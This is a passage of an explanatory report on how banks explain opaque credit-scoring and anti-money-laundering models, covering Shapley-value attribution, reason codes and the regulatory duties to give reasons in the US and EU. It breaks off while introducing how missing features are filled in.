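# Explaining opaque AI models in bank compliance: feature attribution, rule surrogates and their limits

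## Which bank decisions need explaining, and to whom

Banks use models trained on past records to decide who gets a loan, which payments to hold and which customers to investigate for money laundering. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that the path from inputs to output is too complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built them. Customers, bank staff and regulators still want reasons, so banks use separate software to explain the model's outputs. Specialists call these post-hoc explanations because the software computes them after the model is trained. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each feature (an input such as a debt-to-income ratio or a count of cash deposits) a number for its share in the output. Another kind uses a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the opaque one.

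Regulators have no commonly agreed definition of explainability, according to *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD asks that the people affected by an outcome be able to understand how it came about, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far a person can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. A printout of every number in the model would arguably meet the US definition, but it would fail the OECD's because it would not help the people affected understand the outcome.

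"Interpretability" is also used inconsistently. Some writers treat it as a synonym for "explainability". Others, including IBM, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for giving reasons for an output. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) report the same split in the research literature in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and note that researchers do not apply the distinction consistently. From here on, an interpretable model is one simple enough in form for a person to read directly, and an explainable model is one for which some method can supply reasons for an output, even if nobody understands the model.

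### A loan application

Suppose someone applies for a personal loan. The applicant's debts take up 45% of their income, and they have been in their current job for two years and missed one payment in the past year. The lender's software turns the application form and credit file into a row of features. A model uses the row to estimate the probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, say 20%.

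The model is quite likely to be a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting made up 32% of all AI use cases at the firms that replied, far ahead of any other type. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each path through it ends in a number. An ensemble combines many trees. In a random forest, an older design, the trees are trained independently and then vote or average. Boosting works in sequence: as *StableAML* (2026) sets out, each new tree is fitted to the errors that the trees before it have left. The final score is a sum,

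$$F(x) = b + f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_K(x),$$

where $b$ is a starting value that is the same for everybody and $f_k(x)$ is the number at the end of the path that applicant $x$ follows through tree $k$.

A made-up ensemble of three trees is small enough to work through by hand. Its starting value is −2.2, which corresponds to a default probability of 10% on the log-odds scale such models use.

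| Tree | Path this applicant follows | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debts above 40% of income, under three years in the job | +0.6 |
| 2 | a missed payment, debts above 35% of income | +0.5 |
| 3 | at least one year in the job | −0.1 |

The total is −1.2, or a 23% chance of default, and the lender refuses.

Changing just one fact could get the applicant the loan. If tree 1 adds only 0.2 for people with three years or more in the job, the same applicant would score 17% with five years there and get the loan. If tree 2 subtracts 0.2 when there is no missed payment, the original applicant would score 13% without the missed payment and also get the loan. Lower debts could be enough too. The arithmetic gives no basis for calling any one of these facts *the* reason. Tree 1 adds 0.6 for the combination of high debts and a short time in the job, and nothing in the tree determines how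 to divide that 0.6 between them. Shapley values, the basis of the best-known attribution method, are one rule for dividing it.

Real ensembles have hundreds of trees. In a model with 500 trees, each with six levels of questions, a tree can have 64 endpoints, so the model holds up to 32,000 numbers, and each applicant's score is the sum of 500 of them. Someone could in principle merge the trees into a single list of rules, but the list would need a line for every combination of endpoints that an applicant could reach, which is up to 4,096 lines for two trees and 262,144 for three. Reading the trees one by one doesn't help either, because tree 300 is built to correct the errors left by the first 299 and is not a lending policy on its own. The same feature also appears repeatedly, with different thresholds and in combination with different features.

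The lender can print the whole model and recompute any score exactly, but it cannot state the model's policy simply enough for anyone to grasp. To explain a refusal, it therefore computes a feature attribution for the applicant, picks the features that raised the score most, and translates them into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "excessive obligations". In the United States, the lender puts these phrases in the adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that the law requires it to give.

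### A flagged payment

Money-laundering monitoring uses similar data but leads to quite different decisions. The model scores payments or accounts on features that the bank derives from transaction records, such as how many cash deposits a customer makes in a month or how many other accounts they deal with. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes gradient boosting as still the dominant approach in deployed anti-money-laundering (AML) systems, but adds that published work rarely reports how those systems perform in production.

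Some of the features are model outputs. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes a system that computes anomaly scores for every account, attaches the scores of the paying and receiving accounts to each transaction, and then trains the final classifier. An explanation that names "high anomaly score on the receiving account" as the main reason may be accurate, but the analyst still won't know why that score was high.

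The score sets the order in which analysts review alerts, but does not by itself block or report anyone. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026) tested several models at finding mule accounts, whose holders pass on criminal money, and measured how many of each model's top-ranked alerts were true mules. XGBoost, a standard tree-boosting package, placed 99 mules in its first 100 alerts. Over the first 500 alerts, the share of true mules fell to about 56% for all the tree models, against about 68% for models that also use the links between accounts. An analyst could almost rely on the score alone for XGBoost's first 100 alerts, but fewer than half of the next 400 pointed to a mule, so there the analyst needs a way to tell true alerts from false ones.

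In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the analyst judges each alert benign, keeps the customer under watch, or escalates the alert into a case that may end in a report to the authorities. The analyst reads the explanation alongside other material, including the customer's type of business and ownership, earlier alerts, and the bank's own descriptions of known laundering patterns. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes a system in which each alert comes with the three largest feature contributions to the score, a comparison of the account with its own previous 30 days, and a note of whether two separate anomaly detectors agree.

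The same paper estimates the workload at hypothetical transaction volumes. In one scenario the model raises about 255 alerts a day, compared with some 533,000 from the older rule-based system. The model's alerts would occupy 12 to 14 full-time analysts, each handling roughly 20 a day, with a little under half an hour to read each explanation and check it against the account. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* cites a much longer deadline of 60 calendar days for a report, and argues that a bank which drops the human check raises its risk of a fine.

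The customer normally learns nothing of this, since many countries forbid banks to tip off the subject of a report. Only the bank's staff and its supervisors can therefore catch a bad reason in a money-laundering alert, whereas a refused borrower may see a bad reason and dispute it.

### Who reads the explanation

The analyst wants to know what to look at next. "Cash deposits, 14 this month against a usual 2" sends the analyst to particular entries in the account, while a chart of forty bars mostly takes up time. Evite and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, describe business users in finance as numerate people who are not AI specialists. These users need an explanation they can defend in a file note or in an answer to a regulator, not the mechanics of gradient boosting. Evite and colleagues also interviewed 20 finance professionals, who put accuracy and compliance first and saw a system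 without them as a liability, however transparent it was. Once a system met those conditions, ease of understanding decided whether people adopted it. Twenty interviews across several regions and job types are too few to rank these priorities reliably, but they suggest that few practitioners would trade a working model for a readable one.

Validators are bank staff or contractors, independent of the model's developers, who check before and during the model's use whether it is conceptually sound and suited to its purpose. A single refused applicant matters to them mainly as a sample. They want to know whether the score ever falls when missed payments rise, or whether the model relies on a feature that is a proxy for ethnicity. Auditors come later and check whether the bank followed its own procedures, so they need records of which version of the model ran, what data it ran on, and which explanation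 the bank issued at the time.

Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, need to check whether a bank follows the rules on models and on the treatment of customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from the Swiss supervisor FINMA that nobody can critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. They also quote guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do.

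The refused customer has the least information of anyone, having never seen the model, the cutoff or another applicant's file. The customer can use a reason to spot an error in the data or to learn what to change before applying again. For the second use, a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, may be more useful than a ranking of contributions. The applicant above would learn more from "without the missed payment, this application would have succeeded" than from a list with debts at the top.

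### One decision or the whole model, faithful or plausible

The analyst and the customer ask about one output, so they need a local explanation. Validators ask mostly about the model's behaviour across all applicants, which requires a global explanation. The two can disagree without either being wrong. If nearly all of a lender's applicants have been in their jobs for a decade, time in the job will rank near the bottom of a global list of important features, but it can still decide the outcome for an applicant with two years. A lender that copied its reasons from the global list would therefore give many customers a reason that had little to do with their own case. Validators can make the opposite mistake if they rely on a few hundred sensible local explanations, which don't guarantee that the model behaves sensibly in cases nobody sampled.

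An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it seems reasonable to its reader. Evite and colleagues cite Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020) on the danger of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, and see a particular risk of this when a language model writes the reasons.

Suppose a lender's model uses the applicant's email provider as an input. Evite and colleagues cite research in which digital traces of that kind separated good borrowers from bad at least as well as credit bureau scores. The model refuses someone mainly because of their email provider, but the notice gives high debts as the reason. The applicant does have high debts, so a loan officer would find the reason sensible, and the applicant might too, but it is a false account of what the model did. A notice that named the email provider would be faithful, though most people would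 find it absurd. That absurdity would alert a validator to a fault in the model that the plausible reason would have hidden.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model, so testing it requires checking the explanation against the model. Asking analysts whether they find the explanation convincing measures plausibility. Neither property means the decision is correct, since an explanation can faithfully describe a bad model.

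### How widely banks use these methods

The most detailed figures on explanation methods come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. It received replies from 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method. Feature importance, which ranks the inputs by their influence on the model overall, was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP, which computes Shapley values for single decisions, at 64%. More than half of firms used three or more methods. Yet 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only "partial understanding" of the technology, and 34% reported complete understanding. The Bank of England attributed this largely to models bought from outside suppliers.

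These figures are two years old, and a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on October 26, 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the regulators warn that differences in who answered limit the comparison. Generative AI now makes up 56% of reported systems, so gradient boosting's 2024 share is a poor guide to its share today. Gradient boosting may still dominate credit scoring and monitoring. The largest area of AI use is operations and IT, with about 31% of systems.

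Dependence on suppliers has grown most among the systems that firms rate as highly material. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers' AI accounts for 53% of these systems, up from 35% in 2024. While 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, 24% claimed it of those they had bought, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead. More than half said they had difficulty applying model risk principles to bought-in models. Several popular explanation methods need only the ability to run a model on altered inputs, so a bank can produce an attribution chart for a supplier's model that none of its staff has seen inside. This may partly explain why firms use explanation tools widely but only partly understand their models.

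Industry surveys give similar results but call for more caution. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI systems to banks, sponsored a survey for which the research firm FT Longitude questioned 300 bank executives across 31 countries in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that all but one of the 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, and 63% of the executives said they would be willing to use a black-box model if it performed better than an explainable one. The choice was hypothetical, so this figure does not show how many have made it. Only 18% said their bank had fully working governance processes for AI models, a shortfall that the sponsors have a commercial interest in pointing out.

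## What law and supervisors require of an explanation

In 1976, long before lenders used machine learning, Congress amended the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give refused applicants a right to the reasons. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers, sets out the details. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, its adverse action notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

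The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or that the score was too low. The official commentary to the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender does not have to give a set number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

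A stated reason must therefore be a factor that the model used as an input and that was among those that contributed most to the denial of this particular application. Regulation B thus requires reasons that are faithful to what the model computed, not merely plausible. In the commentary's example, a lender that denied an application because of the age of the applicant's car has to state that reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. By the same logic, a lender whose model refused someone mainly because of their email provider has to say so.

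Regulation B does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant with two years in the job could be told only "length of employment" and never learn that three years would have made a difference. The regulation also lets lenders choose how they select the principal reasons, and different methods can produce different reasons.

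### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once explained in two circulars how this duty applied to opaque models. In circular 2022-03, it took the position that the duty had no exception for complex algorithms. In its view, a lender that could not give specific and accurate reasons could not use the model, and not understanding its own model was no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender relying on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. In circular 2023-03, it added that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample forms if that reason did not describe the factors that had actually led to the decision.

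The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The circulars were the agency's reading of the law and not law themselves, so the regulation, its commentary and the appendix containing the sample forms still stand. The appendix makes much the same point as the 2023 circular. In its example, a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies should give "insufficient bank references" as its reason, not "insufficient credit references". The CFPB's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B would leave the notice rules unchanged. It mainly concerned lending programs for disadvantaged groups and discrimination claims based on statistical effects.

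The withdrawal matters most for the footnote. A lender that has not checked a standard attribution method against its model can now argue that the method is good enough, because no CFPB document in force explicitly says otherwise. It would still have to reconcile that argument with the commentary's accuracy requirement, and an unchecked approximation is a weak basis for claiming accuracy. In August 2026, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) answered questions from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee about explainability standards in underwriting, starting from the premise that AI does not change the need for strong consumer protection law.

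### What bank supervisors ask

Bank supervisors in the United States place their own demands on models, which they loosened in 2026. On April 17, the three federal banking agencies issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaces SR 11-7, the general 2011 guidance on models, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

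Validators can use explanation methods when they check whether a model is conceptually sound. For some models, they can evaluate the theory behind the design. For others, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. These are alternatives, so a validator could in principle approve a gradient-boosted credit model by comparing its results with those of a simpler model, without computing an attribution. The agencies set no standard for how faithful an attribution must be if a validator does use one.

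The guidance is also narrow in scope. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI. Their definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would usually not cover a monitoring rule that flags every cash deposit above a set amount, but it does cover a tree ensemble that replaces such a rule. The guidance applies to models bought from suppliers, and the bank should understand the design and data behind them even if the supplier withholds the code. Many banks would struggle to meet that expectation if they know as little about the AI they buy as UK firms report.

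The guidance in SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they say they may still act where poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that cannot justify its adverse action notices therefore risks action under Regulation B, but not for departing from SR 26-2 alone.

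The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded more guidance than the other two agencies. According to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and the handbook booklet its examiners had used. That booklet, updated in 2021, had been far more explicit about explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it required banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use, and examiners were to check whether the bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow.

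Other countries' supervisors ask for more, at least in their written rules. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions completed its guideline E-23, which takes effect on May 1, 2027. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the draft version explicitly said validators should make sure the relevant people can understand the model. A bank cannot meet that expectation by showing that the model predicts well.

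### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that partly fills the gap left by SR 26-2. Following a recent executive order, OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence". The term covers everything that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so a system need not surpass human intelligence to qualify. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, but the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already covers the rest.

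*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of several factors a bank may weigh when rating the risk of a use, along with others such as reversibility and the effect on customers. The OCC suggests basing the rating on the consequences of failure and how much the bank has delegated to the system, not on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible, but it means that opacity alone does not put a model in a higher risk tier. The OCC acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but the framework does not change banks' legal obligations or, as Morrison Foerster notes, set new expectations for them.

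On November 23, Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objected to the OCC's AI guidance for banks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's main complaint, that the framework does not address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's AI work, asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can call its processes credible. Phillip Basil, a colleague, added that the OCC omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category.

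The charge of inconsistency has some support in the text. The framework tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and says banks need not set a separate risk appetite for it, yet its governance component refers to boards possibly setting one. The complaint about refusals is harder to judge. Regulation B already entitles refused applicants to reasons, whatever the OCC tells its examiners. But the framework could change how closely examiners check whether those reasons are accurate. Better Markets has a point here, because a borrower cannot detect a false but believable reason. The group's separate call for independent audits of lending models would address this more directly than its call for a guaranteed explanation.

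### The European right to an explanation

European law starts from data protection rather than credit law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception allows such a decision, they can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. They can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". As *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out, the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble, and scholars long disagreed over whether the binding articles contained one.

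The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide whether a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision. In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how the score was produced, while the agency, which did know, would owe none. The ruling also makes it difficult to avoid the GDPR by having an employee sign off on whatever outcome the score indicates.

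The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had gone further and said what an explanation must contain. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) quotes the opinion as requiring an account of the method and of "the reasons that led to a particular result". The paper interprets "particular result" to mean that the GDPR requires local explanations, and sees their purpose as enabling people to contest decisions.

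The CJEU addressed that question on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made that enables them to understand and challenge it.

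CJEU (2025) required the company to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets to withhold information must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

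The made-up example of the refused loan applicant shows how differently the American and European tests work. The entries marked "doubtful" are open to argument.

| What the lender tells the applicant | Regulation B | GDPR after C-203/22 |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score did not meet our minimum" | Fails: the regulation rules out this answer | Fails: gives no procedure or principles |
| A printout of every tree in the model | Fails: names no principal reasons | Fails: not concise or intelligible |
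| "Excessive obligations; delinquent credit; length of employment" | Passes, if these were the factors that counted most | Doubtful: names the data but not how the model used them |
| "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan" | Doubtful: leaves out the debts, probably a principal reason | Probably passes, if the lender also explains the procedure |

The US rule mainly requires a bank to name factors completely and accurately, while the European rule requires an answer the applicant can use. A bank that operates in both places therefore cannot simply translate its American notice. The European explanation must also be faithful, because the ruling uses the word "actually", so an intelligible account of a procedure that the company did not follow would fail.

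### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants for ordinary consumer loans a more specific right to an explanation. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so the applicant need not show that the decision was solely automated. The consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their own view and ask for a review. Member states were to apply these rules from November 20, 2026, so lenders have little experience with them. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats the GDPR as an important guide to what the explanation must contain, because the wording is so similar, though it concedes that not everyone agrees.

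Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone significantly affected by a decision that relies on a listed high-risk system can obtain an explanation from whoever uses the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the Act as requiring "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The list includes credit scoring of individuals.

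Article 86 affects banks less than this suggests, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the article does not reach consumer credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. It could still apply to lending outside the directive, such as mortgages where an employee genuinely weighs the score alongside other evidence. The act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 86, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, on which the article depends, to as late as December 2027.

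Most legal duties to explain a decision do not cover flagged payments. The credit-scoring entry on the EU AI Act's high-risk list excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the list has no entry for banks' money-laundering monitoring. Regulation B covers credit, so a bank that holds a suspicious payment does not have to send an adverse action notice. The GDPR can still apply if software alone blocks an account, but confidentiality rules limit what the bank may disclose. For most money-laundering alerts, explanations only have to satisfy validators and supervisors.

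### How much explanation is enough

Most guidelines call for banks to apply stricter checks to riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain gets a higher risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note the irony that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. In their paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, they doubt that existing methods can explain such models well enough. Explanations may be inaccurate, change drastically after a small change in the data, or look plausible while misleading, and there is no accepted measure of whether one is correct.

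They propose accepting less explanation in some cases and asking for other protections. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones across a range of different scenarios. If its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", a supervisor could let the bank use it even though it does not fully meet the explainability standard. This waiver would apply only where the shortfall is limited, taking into account how risky the use is.

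In return, the bank would frequently test whether the model gives stable, repeatable results, bring in outside parties for some of those tests, and monitor the model's outputs. It might also need tighter data controls and more human oversight. Automatic "circuit breakers" would halt the model in extreme conditions, and the bank would have to be ready to drop the model quickly if its use could have a large impact. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the authors suggest allowing complex ones only for certain kinds of exposure, or setting a stricter floor on the results.

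The case for the waiver is strongest where the explanation served only to check the model. If a money-laundering model consistently finds more true cases than a simpler one, and repeated tests show that it is stable, a supervisor may reasonably care less about why it ranks one account above another. But a model that always penalises the same proxy for ethnicity will also pass stability tests. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also acknowledge that it is disputed whether complex models perform that much better, citing a Canadian report with the opposite view.

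A supervisor can relax its own standard for models, but in lending it cannot waive an applicant's right to reasons under Regulation B or the GDPR. Knowing that the model is accurate on average and has a circuit breaker does not help an applicant dispute a refusal.

Some legal scholars doubt that technical explanations satisfy the right to an explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports a study in which legal experts assessed explanations of an automated credit decision against the GDPR. The methods included DICE, which generates counterfactuals, and LORE, which fits simple rules around a single decision. The experts appreciated the counterfactuals because they seemed to clarify which features had decided the case, but treated them with caution. Overall, they found that the methods didn't give people enough information, or the right kind, to act on. They considered some of the output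 too complex for an average person, and some of it not strictly an explanation under the GDPR.

The researchers concede that the explanations they showed were incomplete, so a better presentation might have scored higher. The study also came out a month before the ruling in C-203/22, in which the Court looked favourably on something very like a counterfactual. The study's more lasting finding is that the experts preferred a combination of local and global methods, and considered it highly necessary to add a written text explaining the charts and the reasons for the decision.

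An attribution can explain what produced a refusal, but it cannot supply the lender's motives or justify the refusal by showing that the lender was entitled to refuse on those grounds. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* builds its case on this kind of distinction, as its subtitle, "Why Justifiable AI Matters", indicates. Even if a perfectly faithful attribution established that the applicant's email provider added more to the score than anything else, the applicant could still ask why a bank should be allowed to lend on that basis. Only the people who decided to let the model use the feature can answer that.

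## How Shapley values divide a score among its inputs

A lender that must state the principal reasons for a refusal has to rank the features, and with an opaque model the ranking usually comes from a feature attribution. The best-known method uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among players who contributed unequally. In a credit model, the features replace the players and the score replaces the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named this approach SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and released software for it.

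### The formula

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features. The calculation needs a value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output when only the features in a subset $S$ are available. (Getting an output from a model with some of its inputs missing is a real difficulty, and much of the controversy over Shapley values comes from it.) The marginal contribution of feature $i$ is the change in output when $i$ joins $S$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of those changes over every subset that leaves $i$ out:

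$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is revealed, taken over all $n!$ orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. The fraction in the formula weights each set $S$ by the share of those orders in which the members of $S$, and no others, come before $i$.

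Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies all four of these axioms:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ | The contributions add up to the whole difference between the score and the starting point |
| Symmetry | if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$ | Features with the same effect get the same credit |
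| Dummy | if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$ | A feature that never changes the output gets nothing |
| Additivity | $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ | The values for a sum of two models are the sums of their values |

Additivity is convenient for tree ensembles, because software can work out the contributions one tree at a time and add them up.

Lundberg and Lee started from a slightly different list. Its main addition is consistency, which requires that a feature's credit not fall if a change to the model increases the feature's contribution or leaves it the same, regardless of which other features are present. They claimed that consistency makes symmetry redundant. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample and shows that the uniqueness proof needs symmetry. The correction doesn't change the numbers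 SHAP produces, because Shapley values satisfy symmetry anyway.

### Two features and one refusal

Suppose a model estimates default risk, in percent, as

$$f = 10 + 20D + 10M + 30DM,$$

where $D$ is 1 for an applicant with a high debt ratio and $M$ is 1 for an applicant with a missed payment. Someone with neither has a risk of 10%. High debts alone give 30%, a missed payment alone gives 20%, and the two together give 70%. The lender refuses anyone above 40%, so it refuses only applicants with both.

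Take a refused applicant and compare them with someone who has neither problem. There are two orders in which to reveal the features.

| Order | Points for D | Points for M |
|---|---|---|
| D first, then M | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 40 (from 30 to 70) |
| M first, then D | 50 (from 20 to 70) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The two values sum to 60, which is 70 minus 10. D receives its own 20 points plus half of the 30-point interaction, and M receives its own 10 plus the other half. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, 2022) derives the same even split from first principles, then shows that it is a Shapley value. The even split follows from the axioms, so someone who rejected one of them could divide the 30 points differently.

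A cruder method removes each feature in turn and records how far the score falls. Removing the high debts lowers the applicant's risk score by 50 points, and removing the missed payment lowers it by 40. These drops total 90 points instead of the 60 to be explained because the method counts the interaction twice. *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from Zest AI, which sells credit models to lenders, rightly criticises "drop one" methods because they cannot account for interactions.

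### How the reference case decides the reason

The calculation above measured the applicant against someone with neither problem. Here are the results for the same applicant and the same model with other reference cases:

| Reference case | Its risk | Points for D | Points for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 35 | 25 |
| Missed payment only | 20% | 50 | 0 |
| High debts only | 30% | 0 | 40 |

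A missed payment can't explain why the lender treated this applicant differently from another person who also missed one, so all 50 points are assigned to the debts. The lender would have approved all three reference applicants. Depending on which one it picks for comparison, it could report only "excessive obligations", only "delinquent credit", or both. Each answer is correct for the comparison used, but the applicant sees only the reasons.

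Lenders can also average over many reference cases. Suppose that of every 100 applicants, 54 have neither problem, 27 have only high debts, 9 have only a missed payment and 10 have both. If the lender compares the applicant with the 90 it approves, the missed payment gets 27 points and the high debts get 26. The missed payment now comes first because three in ten approved applicants have high debts.

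Running the same comparison on the log-odds scale gives 1.30 for the debts and 1.26 for the missed payment, so the debts rank first again, although only the units have changed. Nair and colleagues recommend log-odds because lenders typically fit their models on that scale and the model is likely to be simpler there. That is a sensible technical reason, but few applicants would guess that the choice of scale could change what their letter says.

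Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly choose a reference with very good values on every feature, and suggest that the median or another percentile may be more reasonable. A third option is the nearest point where the lender would have approved the loan, as in a counterfactual explanation. However, that point varies by applicant and depends on an approval boundary that the lender has estimated from data.

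A case study on simulated credit card data shows how a distant reference point affects the explanation of a refusal. The reference applicant has the 75th-percentile value of each feature and a default probability of 1.6%, far below the 25% cutoff. One refused applicant has a default probability of 29.4%. Measured in log-odds, length of credit history accounts for 59.5% of the difference between the two, and credit inquiries over the past 12 months account for 31.2%. These shares explain the whole distance from an excellent applicant, but the refused applicant missed approval by only 4.4 percentage points, and different features might account for that smaller gap.

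*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favours the model's average output as the starting point, arguing that a hand-picked reference can be arbitrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) had already pointed out that the average may not correspond to any possible case. In the example, the average risk over all 100 applicants is 22.3%, but the model gives no applicant that figure. The average also includes the ten refused applicants, who are an odd standard for explaining a refusal.

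### Filling in the missing features

Computing $v(S)$ requires the model's output with some features absent. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the software has to fill in values, and there are two main rules for choosing them.

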